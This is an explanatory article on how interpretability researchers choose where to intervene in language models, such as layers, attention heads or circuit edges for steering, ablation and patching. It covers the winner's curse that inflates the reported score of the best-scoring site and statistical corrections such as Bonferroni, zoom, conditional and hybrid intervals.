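# Choosing where to intervene in a neural network, and how far the choice can be trusted

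## How do researchers choose where to intervene in a network?

Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained neural networks, often by changing something in the middle of a language model's computation and seeing how the output changes. They could intervene in a great many places, and they can seldom predict the right one from theory. So they try many places, score each on a set of prompts, keep the one that scores best, and report its score. That score can be a poor guide to how well the intervention will work later, partly for statistical reasons and partly because of what researchers choose to measure.

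### The places

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the stream, anything an early layer adds can affect every later layer.

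A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between token positions. For example, to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", a model must carry the information that "keys" is plural to the end of the phrase. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of thousands of simple units called neurons. The activations of a head, MLP or neuron are the numbers it produces on a given prompt.

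Some researchers instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which often has tens of thousands of them. Each direction is called an SAE latent and ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as a mention of a city.

The number of places where researchers can intervene depends on how finely they divide the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 components in each of five models when a component meant a whole attention head or a whole MLP, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when it meant a single MLP neuron. Even small models have many connections between components, called edges. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019.

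### The interventions

Steering a model means adding a fixed vector to its residual stream while it runs. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) write this as h ← h + αv in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, where h is the stream at one layer, v is the steering vector and α is its strength. Researchers usually compute v by running the model on texts that show some behaviour and on matching texts that show the opposite, then subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's. A positive α then pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away.

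Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many prompts. Zero is the cruder choice because it may lie outside the range of values the model normally produces, which can disrupt the model even if the ablated part was unimportant.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. One run uses a clean prompt, and the other uses a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. Hanna and colleagues use "The keys on the cabinet" as the clean prompt, which a model should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted one, which calls for "is". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but copies in one component's activation from the corrupted run. If this shifts the model's prediction towards "is", that component was carrying information about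 whether the subject is singular or plural.

### The pipeline

Studies that choose a place by trying many of them mostly follow the same steps:

1. List K candidates. A candidate may be a layer, a head, a latent, an edge or a set of these.
2. Give every candidate a selection score on each of n prompts, and average. Call the average for candidate i its observed score, s̄ᵢ.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest observed score, the winner, or keep the top k.
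4. Report how well the winner did.

Studies differ most in the last step, evaluating the chosen location. Some report its score on the same prompts used to choose it, while others test it again on new prompts. Even when a paper uses the term "held-out", it is not always clear which it did.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from pairs of multiple-choice questions with opposite answers filled in. They added each vector at every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat in turn, with strengths of −1 and 1, and measured the effect on 50 questions per behaviour. The effect was largest at layer 13 and its neighbours, and the main results come from layer 13. The 50 questions were not used to build the vectors, but they were used both to choose the layer and to measure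 the reported effect.

It is debatable how much this matters here. All seven behaviours peaked at similar depths, both in this model and in a larger one, which is unlikely to be chance. In the larger model, layer 14 or 15 usually did best, but the published results for it also come from layer 13, so they are not strictly the best layer's scores. Still, 50 questions are too few to show whether layer 13 really beats layer 12, or whether its effect would be as large on 50 other questions. The sweep is still in use. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used it to pick layers 13, 18 and 30 in three newer models. They describe their criterion in one place as the strongest behavioural effect and in another as the most balanced effect in both directions, and these could favour different layers.

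Researchers have more candidates to consider when they choose among attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so K is 1,024. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) wanted to make this model answer more truthfully. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true answers from false ones using only that head's activations. They then ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on validation data. The best head reached 83.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. They selected the top 48 heads and shifted those heads' activations in the direction associated with true answers while the model wrote its responses.

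They handled the data more carefully. They ranked heads and computed directions on one half of the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, then tested on the other half and repeated the process with the halves swapped. They chose the number of heads and the intervention strength in a separate sweep on 81 questions from the same benchmark. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. They ranked the heads by probe accuracy, but this reported score is for the answers the model gave after the intervention.

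Circuit research looks for a circuit, a small subset of a model's components and the connections (edges) between them, that carries out some behaviour. Patching every edge in turn takes a lot of compute because each edge needs its own run of the model. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) instead estimated the effect of patching each edge. They multiplied the difference between the edge's corrupted and clean activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes as that activation changes. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all edges at once. The researchers averaged its absolute value over many pairs of prompts, sorted the edges by the result and kept the top k. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also justifies ranking edges by gradients on the grounds that it takes less compute.

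In this case, researchers select a whole set of edges or components. Hanna and colleagues refined the estimate by averaging gradients at several points between the two prompts. Using datasets of 190 to 2,000 examples, they looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, or several hundred, and preserved at least 85% of its performance. Li and Subramani ranked components with this refined method and with another, drew their circuits from 1,000 prompts per task, and used 200 different prompts to measure the damage from ablating those circuits.

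### What else gets tuned

Counting only layers or heads understates K, because researchers usually tune other settings too. Hundia and colleagues describe a standard steering sweep that tries five strengths at each of 22 layers, for a total of 110 steered runs per behaviour. They chose among these on 50 validation questions and reported accuracy on 50 test questions. When the model writes free text, researchers must also choose which tokens supply the activations for the steering vector. Hundia and colleagues compared three options: the average over the whole response, its last token, and the last token before the response begins. Searching over these as well would give 330 candidates.

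Researchers also choose a location within the layer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four points inside each layer at which to take activations. They chose the layer and location first, then used a validation set to pick the strength from six values. A joint search over 32 layers, four locations and six strengths would have had 768 candidates. Steering at several layers together creates far more, since a model with 32 layers has more than four billion possible sets of layers. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, call exhaustive search over sets of layers impractical.

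The prompt format and the choice of tokens that receive the vector are easier to overlook. Hundia and colleagues ended every prompt in their multiple-choice tests with an open bracket, so that the answer letter would come next, and added the vector at the bracket. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Both choices are reasonable, but a researcher who tries one, dislikes the results and switches to the other has doubled K, and may never report having tried both.

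When there are many candidates, researchers are also tempted to score each one on very few prompts. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) first tested two layers at five strengths, trying each of the ten combinations on five random questions, and then ran a finer sweep around the best combination.

Sometimes the selection score is the same effect that the researchers want to demonstrate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that recover from a steering vector while still generating text. For one model, the researchers ran everything at two layers and kept the layer where recovery was more frequent. For another, they switched to a layer that gave clearer results, and they acknowledge that choosing a layer afterwards for its favourable results could introduce bias. They say they fixed that layer before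 the main ablation experiments, which limits any such bias to the earlier results.

### How exact is a score?

Every score in these examples is an average over a limited number of prompts, and other prompts would have given a different average. The observed score s̄ᵢ therefore differs from the true average μᵢ, which is the score candidate i would get over the whole population of prompts that the researcher sampled from. The standard error measures how far apart the two typically are. Researchers estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the single-prompt scores by the square root of n, the number of prompts, so using four times as many prompts halves it.

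In one result from Hundia and colleagues, steering Qwen3.5-9B towards a survival instinct gave an accuracy of 0.80 on the test questions, or 40 answers out of 50. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), about 0.057, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends roughly two standard errors to each side, runs from 0.69 to 0.91. Differences between layers are often much smaller than this interval. When Hundia and colleagues picked the layer by a geometric measure that takes less computation than a full sweep, the median loss in accuracy was 0.04, or two questions out of 50. Comparisons between layers on the same questions are somewhat more precise than the interval suggests, since a hard question tends to be hard at every layer. With five questions per candidate, as in the coarse search above, the standard error is more than three times as large as with 50.

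The "95%" means that if someone repeated the study many times with fresh prompts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true average. The share that actually do is called the interval's coverage. The textbook calculation assumes that the researcher chose the candidate before looking at these prompts. If the researcher instead chose it because it scored best on them, the actual coverage can be lower than 95%.

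### Why a reported score may not hold

One reason is luck in the selection data. Each observed score is the candidate's true average plus chance error, so the highest of K scores is likely to belong to a candidate whose error was favourable. This is the winner's curse, and its size depends on K, n and how far apart the candidates' true averages are.

A score may also measure something other than the effect of the intervention. Probe accuracy measures how well a classifier can extract information from a head, but the model may not use that information. Researchers also use gradients to estimate the effects of patching, but when Syed and colleagues compared the two on one small model, the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real patching effects (R² = 0.27).

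Finally, researchers may choose where to intervene using one population of prompts (the source distribution), while people use the intervention on another (the target distribution). An estimate that is accurate for multiple-choice questions can be wrong for conversations. Im and Li state that they did not investigate how steering carries over to new distributions.

These problems can occur separately. Li and colleagues tested their chosen heads on questions not used in the ranking, which addresses the risk that some heads ranked well by chance. They also scored the model's answers as well as the probes. However, both sets of questions in their main experiment came from TruthfulQA.

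## How much does picking the best candidate inflate its score?

The winner's curse is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose K candidates share the same true average μ, and each observed score misses it by an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. Then s̄ᵢ = μ + s·Zᵢ, where Z₁ to Z_K are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the largest Z wins, so the winner's observed score is μ + s·max(Z₁, …, Z_K). On average it exceeds the truth by

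s × κ_K, where κ_K = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)].

A single draw averages zero, so a researcher who tests only one candidate gets an unbiased score. The larger of two draws averages 0.56, and the largest of 32 averages 2.07. There is no simple exact formula for κ_K, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* (Gwern) lists values for up to 200 draws. For larger K, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln K) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 draws. The better-known shortcut √(2 ln K) is too high at these sizes, giving 2.63 instead of 2.07 for 32 draws.

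Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each of 32 layers and tests every probe on 200 prompts, and each probe has a true accuracy of 0.70. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), about 0.032, so the highest score should be about 0.70 + 2.07 × 0.032, or 0.77. The textbook 95% interval around that score runs from 0.71 to 0.83 and excludes the true value. If the researcher searches 1,000 SAE latents instead, the highest score should be about 0.81, even though no latent has a true accuracy above 0.70.

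| Candidates (K) | κ_K | Winner's expected accuracy, 200 prompts | Winner's expected accuracy, 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 110 | 2.54 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The excess grows slowly with K. Repeating the 32-layer sweep with another prompt format and keeping the best of all 64 results adds less than one percentage point to it. Even with 32,491 candidates, the number of edges in GPT-2 small, κ is only about 4.1. The number of prompts matters more. Going from 32 candidates to 1,000 raises the excess by a little over half, and increasing the number of prompts from 200 to about 490 would cancel that increase.

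### What makes the excess smaller

Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and therefore the excess. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this kind of selection in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four new versions of its instruction, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a fixed set of items. With 16 selection items, the final instruction's score on those items was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 selection items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

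Those totals built up over many rounds on the same items, so they do not test the formula for a single choice. The first accepted rewrite in a run is closer to that case. Hu and Tang predicted how much its score would be overstated, using a fuller model that allows for real differences between rewrites and for the rule that only apparent improvements are accepted. They predicted 9.0 points with 16 items and 3.8 with 64, and observed 9.1 and 3.2. The predictions were accurate only on average, and were off by several points in some individual settings. Using more prompts also does not correct for a candidate that wins because it happens to suit the source distribution.

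The excess also falls when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because it then needs no luck to win. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) calculates this for three candidates. If all three are equal, the winner's score is 0.85 standard errors too high on average. If their true scores lie one standard error apart, the excess is still 0.54, and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard errors, the excess is 0.07 and the best candidate wins 98% of the time. Because of a simulation error, the original paper showed the excess falling much faster, to 0.22 at a spacing of one standard error. In the 32-layer example, one standard error is about three points of accuracy, so layers whose true accuracies differ by three points can still produce a sizeable winner's curse.

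Correlation between candidates helps too. If the 200 prompts happen to be easy, every layer scores well, and this gives no layer an advantage over the others. Suppose the errors of any two candidates have correlation ρ. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance ρs² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)s². Only the private parts affect which candidate wins, and the shared part averages zero over repeated datasets, so the expected excess becomes

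s × √(1 − ρ) × κ_K.

With ρ = 0.75, the excess halves, and the best-scoring of the 32 equal layers should score about 0.73. Hu and Tang's model also divides error into shared and private parts. In their runs, the private part made up roughly 44% to 60% of the variance, so the shared part would cut the excess by a quarter to a third. Adjacent layers probably share more of their error than rewritten instructions do, since each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives.

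*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) trained probes at 12 evenly spaced layers and divided the words it tested into three groups. It compared the peak accuracy over all layers with the accuracy from choosing the layer on two groups and testing it on the third. The peak was higher by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That difference hardly matters for a claim that the information is present, but a gap of nearly two percentage points could decide a comparison between two similar methods.

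### When the textbook interval fails

Picking the highest score also makes the usual confidence interval around it miss the true score more often than it should. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 100 independent candidates, each with one observed score and a standard error of 1. Ninety-nine had a true score of 0. The last had a true score of 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong). For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets and put the textbook 90% confidence interval around the highest score in each. The interval contained that candidate's true score in 0.85% of datasets with no signal, 77.9% with medium signal and 88.8% with strong signal.

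Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer as the first figure, even though that figure looks implausibly low. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, so the top candidate's interval can contain its true score only if the highest of the 100 errors is below 1.645 standard errors. Each error has a 95% chance of being below that limit, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For 32 equal and independent layers with 95% intervals, the same calculation gives 0.975³², or about 44%.

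With medium signal, the truly best candidate scores highest a little over 80% of the time, and its interval then usually contains the true value. In the remaining datasets, one of the 99 others scores highest because its value was overestimated by about three standard errors, so its interval lies entirely above zero. With strong signal, the best candidate scores highest nearly every time. The data then have almost no influence on the choice, and the textbook interval works about as well as it would for a candidate named in advance.

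A correction therefore matters most where candidates are nearly tied, and searches inside language models vary widely in how close their candidates are. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranked 144 attention heads by the effect of ablating them on a copying task. The ranking was almost identical on held-out prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On those prompts, the top five heads had a mean effect of 0.412 nats (a unit of log-probability), compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random, so luck can have contributed little to the result.

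Near ties are also easy to find. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model was about to write working code. The paper split 444 programming tasks at random 50 times and chose a layer each time using the training part of the split. Eight different layers were chosen at least once, the most frequent only 16 times. The paper tested each chosen layer on tasks that were not used to choose it, which avoids the bias. The best test score from a sweep of layers like these would probably have been too high.

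### Three things a researcher might want to know

Picking one of several tied layers does little harm, even though its score is misleading. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, make this precise for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the best performer. Write w for the winner and b for the candidate that is truly best. The observed score s̄_w can then be wrong about two different quantities, and the choice itself can have a cost:

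- s̄_w − μ_w is the error about the winner's own true score.
- s̄_w − μ_b is the error about the best candidate's true score.
- μ_b − μ_w is the regret, the performance lost by choosing w when b was better.

The regret equals the first error minus the second. Suppose the winning layer scores 0.77 but has a true accuracy of 0.70, while another layer has a true accuracy of 0.72. The first error is 0.77 − 0.70 = 0.07, the second is 0.77 − 0.72 = 0.05, and the regret is 0.02.

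Both errors are zero or positive on average, whatever the true scores are. The winner's observed score is always at least as high as candidate b's, which averages μ_b, so the winner's observed score must average at least μ_b. Since no candidate's true score exceeds μ_b, the winner's observed score overstates its own true score by at least as much as it overstates μ_b.

Anyone who plans to use a steering vector at the chosen layer needs the winner's true score. A claim about how accurately any layer encodes a property concerns the best candidate's true score. Regret is the natural measure for comparing two search methods. When all candidates have the same true score, regret is zero, even though the winner's score is then most inflated. Regret depends only on which candidate the researcher picks, so adjusting the reported score afterwards cannot reduce it. Statisticians have several ways to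 correct the estimate or its interval, but Berman and colleagues found that a method that does well on one of these targets can do badly on another.

### What neuroscience learned

Brain researchers had the same problem with functional MRI (fMRI), which divides a scan into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Many studies used the same data to pick the voxels that responded most to a task and to report how strongly those voxels responded. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised this practice as "double dipping" in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They checked the fMRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008 and found it in 57 of 134, as Begley reported in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. The statistician Leo Breiman, quoted by Neufeld and colleagues, had called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community"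 in 1992.

Double dipping can distort measurements other than the one used for selection. The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, simulated four conditions, A to D. Choosing a region because it responded more to A than to D also produced a significant difference between A and B, although the true difference was zero. Voxels qualified partly because noise had raised their response to A, and that noise affects every comparison involving A. The difference disappeared when independent data defined the region. Similarly, a researcher who chooses a layer by its effect on refusals and then reports its effect on politeness from the same responses may overestimate both effects.

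A related error is to test many candidates without correcting for how many there are. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotions the people were feeling. They tested each voxel for a difference between the photographs and rest, with a threshold of p < 0.001, and several voxels in the brain cavity passed. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so roughly 130 should pass that threshold by chance. None of the salmon's voxels passed after standard corrections for the number of tests.

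Bennett and colleagues distinguish failing to correct for the number of tests, which leads researchers to report effects that do not exist, from double dipping, which leads them to overstate the size of effects that may be real. A stricter threshold addresses the first problem but can make the second worse, because a weak effect needs more luck to pass it. Partly for this reason, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, urge neuroscientists to show weaker results alongside the significant ones. Interpretability researchers could likewise publish every candidate's score, so that readers can see how close the others came to the best one.

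### Dead salmons in neural networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the argument to networks. It replaces the fish with a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT, an older language model, and measured how strongly many directions in its layers correlated with whether a review was positive. Some of the correlations were significant at p < 0.05. The paper also cites work on random networks in which sparse autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features and circuit searches found seemingly valid circuits.

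Only some of these findings come from luck in a search. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the film-review correlations. But probes on random networks also predict the sentiment of held-out reviews better than guessing, so luck in the selection data cannot fully explain their scores. A random network still receives the words of the review, and its layers preserve some information about them. The probe's score is real, but it is poor evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, which includes uncorrected searches, from a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed about it.

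*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones and took the best of 29 layers. To see how good a result luck alone could produce, it randomly swapped the labels within pairs of true and false statements and reran the whole analysis 200 times. Each run chose its best layer again, so it had the same chance of finding a lucky one. None matched the real result, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005.

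Shuffling labels tests whether the activations carry any information about the property, but not whether training put it there. To test that, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares the trained network with randomised copies. At every layer of the trained BERT, sentiment probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, probes that predicted the locations of places from the final layers clearly beat those on the randomised versions, though much of the information was already in the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer.

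## Can the estimate be corrected using the same data?

After a sweep, a researcher can often compute a valid confidence interval for μ_w, the winner's true average score on the source distribution, without collecting more prompts. The methods come from selective inference, the branch of statistics that deals with quantities the data helped to choose. They correct only for luck in the selection data, so a corrected probe accuracy still doesn't measure the effect of intervening, and it still applies only to prompts like those in the sweep.

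In the earlier sweep of 32 equally good layers, each with a true accuracy of 0.70, the winner scores 0.767 on average with 200 prompts and a standard error of 0.0324. The textbook 95% interval around that score, 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from 0.703 to 0.831 and just excludes the true accuracy.

### Covering every candidate at once

The researcher can build simultaneous intervals, one for each of the 32 layers, that are wide enough for all 32 to contain their layers' true accuracies in 95% of datasets. The chosen layer's interval is one of the 32, so it contains that layer's true accuracy at least 95% of the time, however the researcher chose it.

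The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to build simultaneous confidence intervals for the 32 layers. It divides the permitted 5% error rate equally, so each interval may miss its true value with probability 0.05/32, or about 0.16%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, 5%, however the layers' errors depend on each other. Each interval therefore extends 3.16 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The winning layer's interval runs from 0.665 to 0.869, which contains 0.70.

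The interval widens slowly as the number of candidates grows. It extends 3.51 standard errors each way for 110 steered runs, 4.06 for 1,000 SAE latents, and 4.81 for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. A researcher who cannot remember exactly how many variants they tried can therefore guess high without widening the interval much. Doubling the count from 32 to 64 moves the limits from 3.16 to 3.36 standard errors.

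Bonferroni intervals are wider than necessary when the candidate layers' errors are correlated, because correlated intervals tend to miss their true values together. If the researcher knows the joint distribution of the errors, they can simulate all 32 errors at once, record the largest in either direction, and repeat many times. The half-width needed is the value that this largest error stays below in 95% of simulations. For independent layers it is 3.16 standard errors, almost the same as Bonferroni. If every pair of layers has correlation 0.75, it falls to about 2.80.

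### Spending less on the losers

Bonferroni allows as much error for a layer that scores no better than guessing as for the runner-up. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, proposed a method called the zoom correction, which allots most of the 5% to candidates that had a real chance of winning. It works by checking which combinations of true scores are compatible with the data:

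1. Write down one possible list of true scores for all 32 layers. For each layer j, let Δ_j be the gap between its true score and the best true score on the list.
2. Draw a range around each true score. Its radius is r or Δ_j/2, whichever is larger.
3. Use the smallest r for which all 32 observed scores would fall inside their ranges at least 95% of the time. Zrnic and Fithian call this the active radius.
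4. Keep the list if the scores actually observed all fall inside their ranges, and discard it otherwise.

The winner's interval runs from the winner's lowest true score on any surviving list to its highest. A layer far behind the best one gets such a wide range that its score almost never falls outside it, so the layer uses almost none of the 5%. Widening the range does no harm because it still does not overlap the best layer's range. The layer therefore cannot win as long as every score stays within its range.

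Nobody has to check every list. Zrnic and Fithian proved that one worst-case list settles the matter for each possible value of the winner's score, which reduces the search to an equation. Let d_j be the observed gap between the winner and layer j, and let S(r) be the chance that a single score misses its true value by more than r. The lower limit then lies a distance r below the winner's score, where r solves

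Σ_j S(max{r, (d_j − r)/3}) = 0.05.

For the upper limit, d_j + r replaces d_j − r. The sum is another union bound, so this version also works under any dependence between candidates. Researchers who know the joint distribution can use that instead of the union bound and get a narrower interval.

Suppose the winner and four other layers score about the same, while the remaining 27 trail by 15 standard errors (about 0.24 in accuracy with 800 prompts). Both limits then lie 2.58 standard errors from the winner's score, as they would with a Bonferroni correction for five layers. If all 31 other layers trail by that much, the limits lie 1.96 standard errors away, as they would with no correction.

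The zoom correction, however, raises the lower limit above Bonferroni's only if some layer trails the best one by more than four times the Bonferroni half-width, or 12.7 standard errors. With 200 prompts that gap is 0.41, so a layer would have to score below 0.36, which is worse than guessing. The correction therefore cannot raise the lower limit of 0.665 in the 32-layer example, even if most of the layers are useless. With 800 prompts the required gap is about 0.20, and layers that score at the level of guessing begin to drop out of the correction. The upper limit starts to improve at half the required gap, but researchers usually care more about the lower limit.

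The same interval is also valid for the true score of the best candidate, which may not be the one that won, and a variant covers the top k candidates together. The method can also list every candidate that might be the best. Zrnic and Fithian tried this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two language models' answers. The Bonferroni correction left nine models that could have had the highest true win rate, and the zoom correction left six. In the 32-layer example, the list would contain every layer within 0.205 of the top score, which would normally be all 32.

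### Conditioning on who won

Another approach asks how a layer's score behaves in the datasets where that layer wins. It is no longer normally distributed there, because in datasets where it scored low, some other layer won. Neufeld and colleagues describe the standard solution, which also holds the runner-up's score fixed at its observed value l. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner's score then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_w and everything below l cut off. The chance that it reaches x or more is

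P(s̄_w ≥ x | s̄_w > l) = [1 − Φ((x − μ_w)/s)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ_w)/s)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. To get a 95% interval, the researcher puts the winner's observed score in for x and keeps every value of μ_w that makes this probability between 0.025 and 0.975. The value that makes it exactly 0.5 serves as a corrected estimate, equally likely to be too high or too low.

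This is a simple case of the polyhedral method, which Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor introduced in 2016 for regression. The condition that this layer beat the other 31 amounts to 31 linear inequalities, which together define a polyhedron in the space of possible datasets, hence the name.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the winner finished. In every row below, the winner scores 0.767 on 200 prompts, so the textbook interval stays at 0.703 to 0.831 and Bonferroni's at 0.665 to 0.869. The last column shows a hybrid method that limits the interval's length.

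| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | Conditional 95% interval | Hybrid 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts (0.100) | 0.767 | 0.701 to 0.831 | 0.700 to 0.832 |
| 10 prompts (0.050) | 0.764 | 0.677 to 0.830 | 0.675 to 0.832 |
| 3 prompts (0.015) | 0.728 | 0.505 to 0.825 | 0.645 to 0.827 |
| 1 prompt (0.005) | 0.626 | −0.009 to 0.810 | 0.645 to 0.812 |

When the winning layer has a clear lead, the conditional interval is almost the same as the textbook one. With a lead of 20 prompts, it narrowly excludes 0.70, but 32 equally good layers would very rarely produce such a lead. They typically produce a lead of about three prompts, and the interval then extends almost down to chance accuracy. With a lead of one prompt, it extends below zero, which is impossible for an accuracy. The corrected estimate is also unstable near a tie. It drops by a tenth when the lead shrinks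 from three prompts to one, even though the winner's score is unchanged.

When the lead is small, two explanations fit the data about equally well. The layer's accuracy may really be near 0.77, or it may be far lower and the layer won through extreme luck. The improbability of such a win doesn't count against the second explanation, because the calculation takes the win as given and uses only how far the winner's score lies above the cut-off. A very poor layer that got over the cut-off would probably have only just cleared it, which is what the researcher saw.

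For a small lead of g standard errors, the lower limit is roughly 3.7/g standard errors below the winner's estimate, so halving the lead doubles the distance. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that the expected length of such an interval is infinite whenever the cut-off leaves the distribution bounded on one side. Each interval is finite, but very small leads are common enough that the average of 1/g diverges. They also found that extreme lengths become rare slowly, with an interval ten times as long being about a tenth as likely far out in the tail.

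Their theorem has an exception that can apply when the researcher picks the candidate whose average effect is largest in absolute value. The winning effect can then lie either above l or below −l, so its distribution has a gap between −l and l and is unbounded on both sides. The 95% interval is then at most 2l longer than the textbook interval, provided that the researcher does not also condition on the effect's sign.

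Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed the hybrid method to keep the conditional interval from becoming extremely wide. It sets aside a small part β of the total error rate α and builds simultaneous intervals that all hold with probability 1 − β. It then computes a conditional interval under the added assumption that the winner's simultaneous interval contains its true score. This rules out true scores so low that the winner could only have won by enormous luck. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains why the conditional interval needs coverage of (1 − α)/(1 − β) under that assumption. The assumption holds with probability at least 1 − β, so the overall coverage is at least 1 − α.

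The table uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.005, following Zrnic and Fithian, who set β to a tenth of α in their experiments. The simultaneous intervals then extend 3.78 standard errors, or 0.122, from the estimate, so the hybrid interval cannot go below about 0.645, however close the runner-up was. Its upper limit also stays well below Bonferroni's because it accounts for the winner's estimate being more likely to be too high than too low. After a clear win, the hybrid interval is slightly wider than the textbook one because β is still reserved for the simultaneous intervals, which are not needed in that case.

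Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, compared such methods in simulations with 100 independent candidates, and the hybrid did extremely well. Zrnic and Fithian agree that it usually gives the shortest intervals when scores are roughly normal and their covariance is known. It does less well when many candidates are clearly inferior, because its first stage is an ordinary simultaneous correction over all of them. Zrnic and Fithian suggest using the zoom correction for that stage instead.

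### Choosing with some noise

Conditional intervals become so long because the choice changes abruptly at a threshold, where one more wrong answer would have changed the winner. Adding random noise to the scores before choosing makes the probability of each choice change gradually with the scores. This makes the choice slightly worse on average but leaves more information for the estimate.

Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. They compare the noisy choice with a guess at the winner by someone who knows how the scores are distributed but has not seen the data. Because the guess does not depend on the data, an ordinary interval for the guessed candidate fails at its usual rate. If the noisy choice is at most e^η times as likely as the guess to pick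 any given candidate, its interval fails at most e^η times as often. The researcher can therefore keep the error rate at α by building the interval with an error rate of α × e^(−η), apart from a small allowance for unusual datasets.

This requires a lot of noise. For the 32 layers, with η = 1 and half the error rate reserved for that allowance, the interval extends 2.60 standard errors each way. But the noise has a standard deviation of 9.5 standard errors, or 0.31 in accuracy, so the choice of layer is practically random. With η = 2, the noise is half as large and the interval extends 2.93 standard errors each way. Zrnic and Jordan cite a correction by Benjamini and colleagues that adds no noise and, for independent scores, extends the interval 2.97 standard errors each way.

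Perry and colleagues object that the interval is centred on the chosen candidate's observed score, which is still too high on average. The interval must therefore be wide enough to make up for the bias. They used the same noisy choice, computed the winner's distribution given that choice, and got much narrower intervals at every setting they tried. For the winner's curse, their intervals were narrower than even the narrowest valid interval centred on the observed score, which can't be computed in practice because it requires knowing the true scores.

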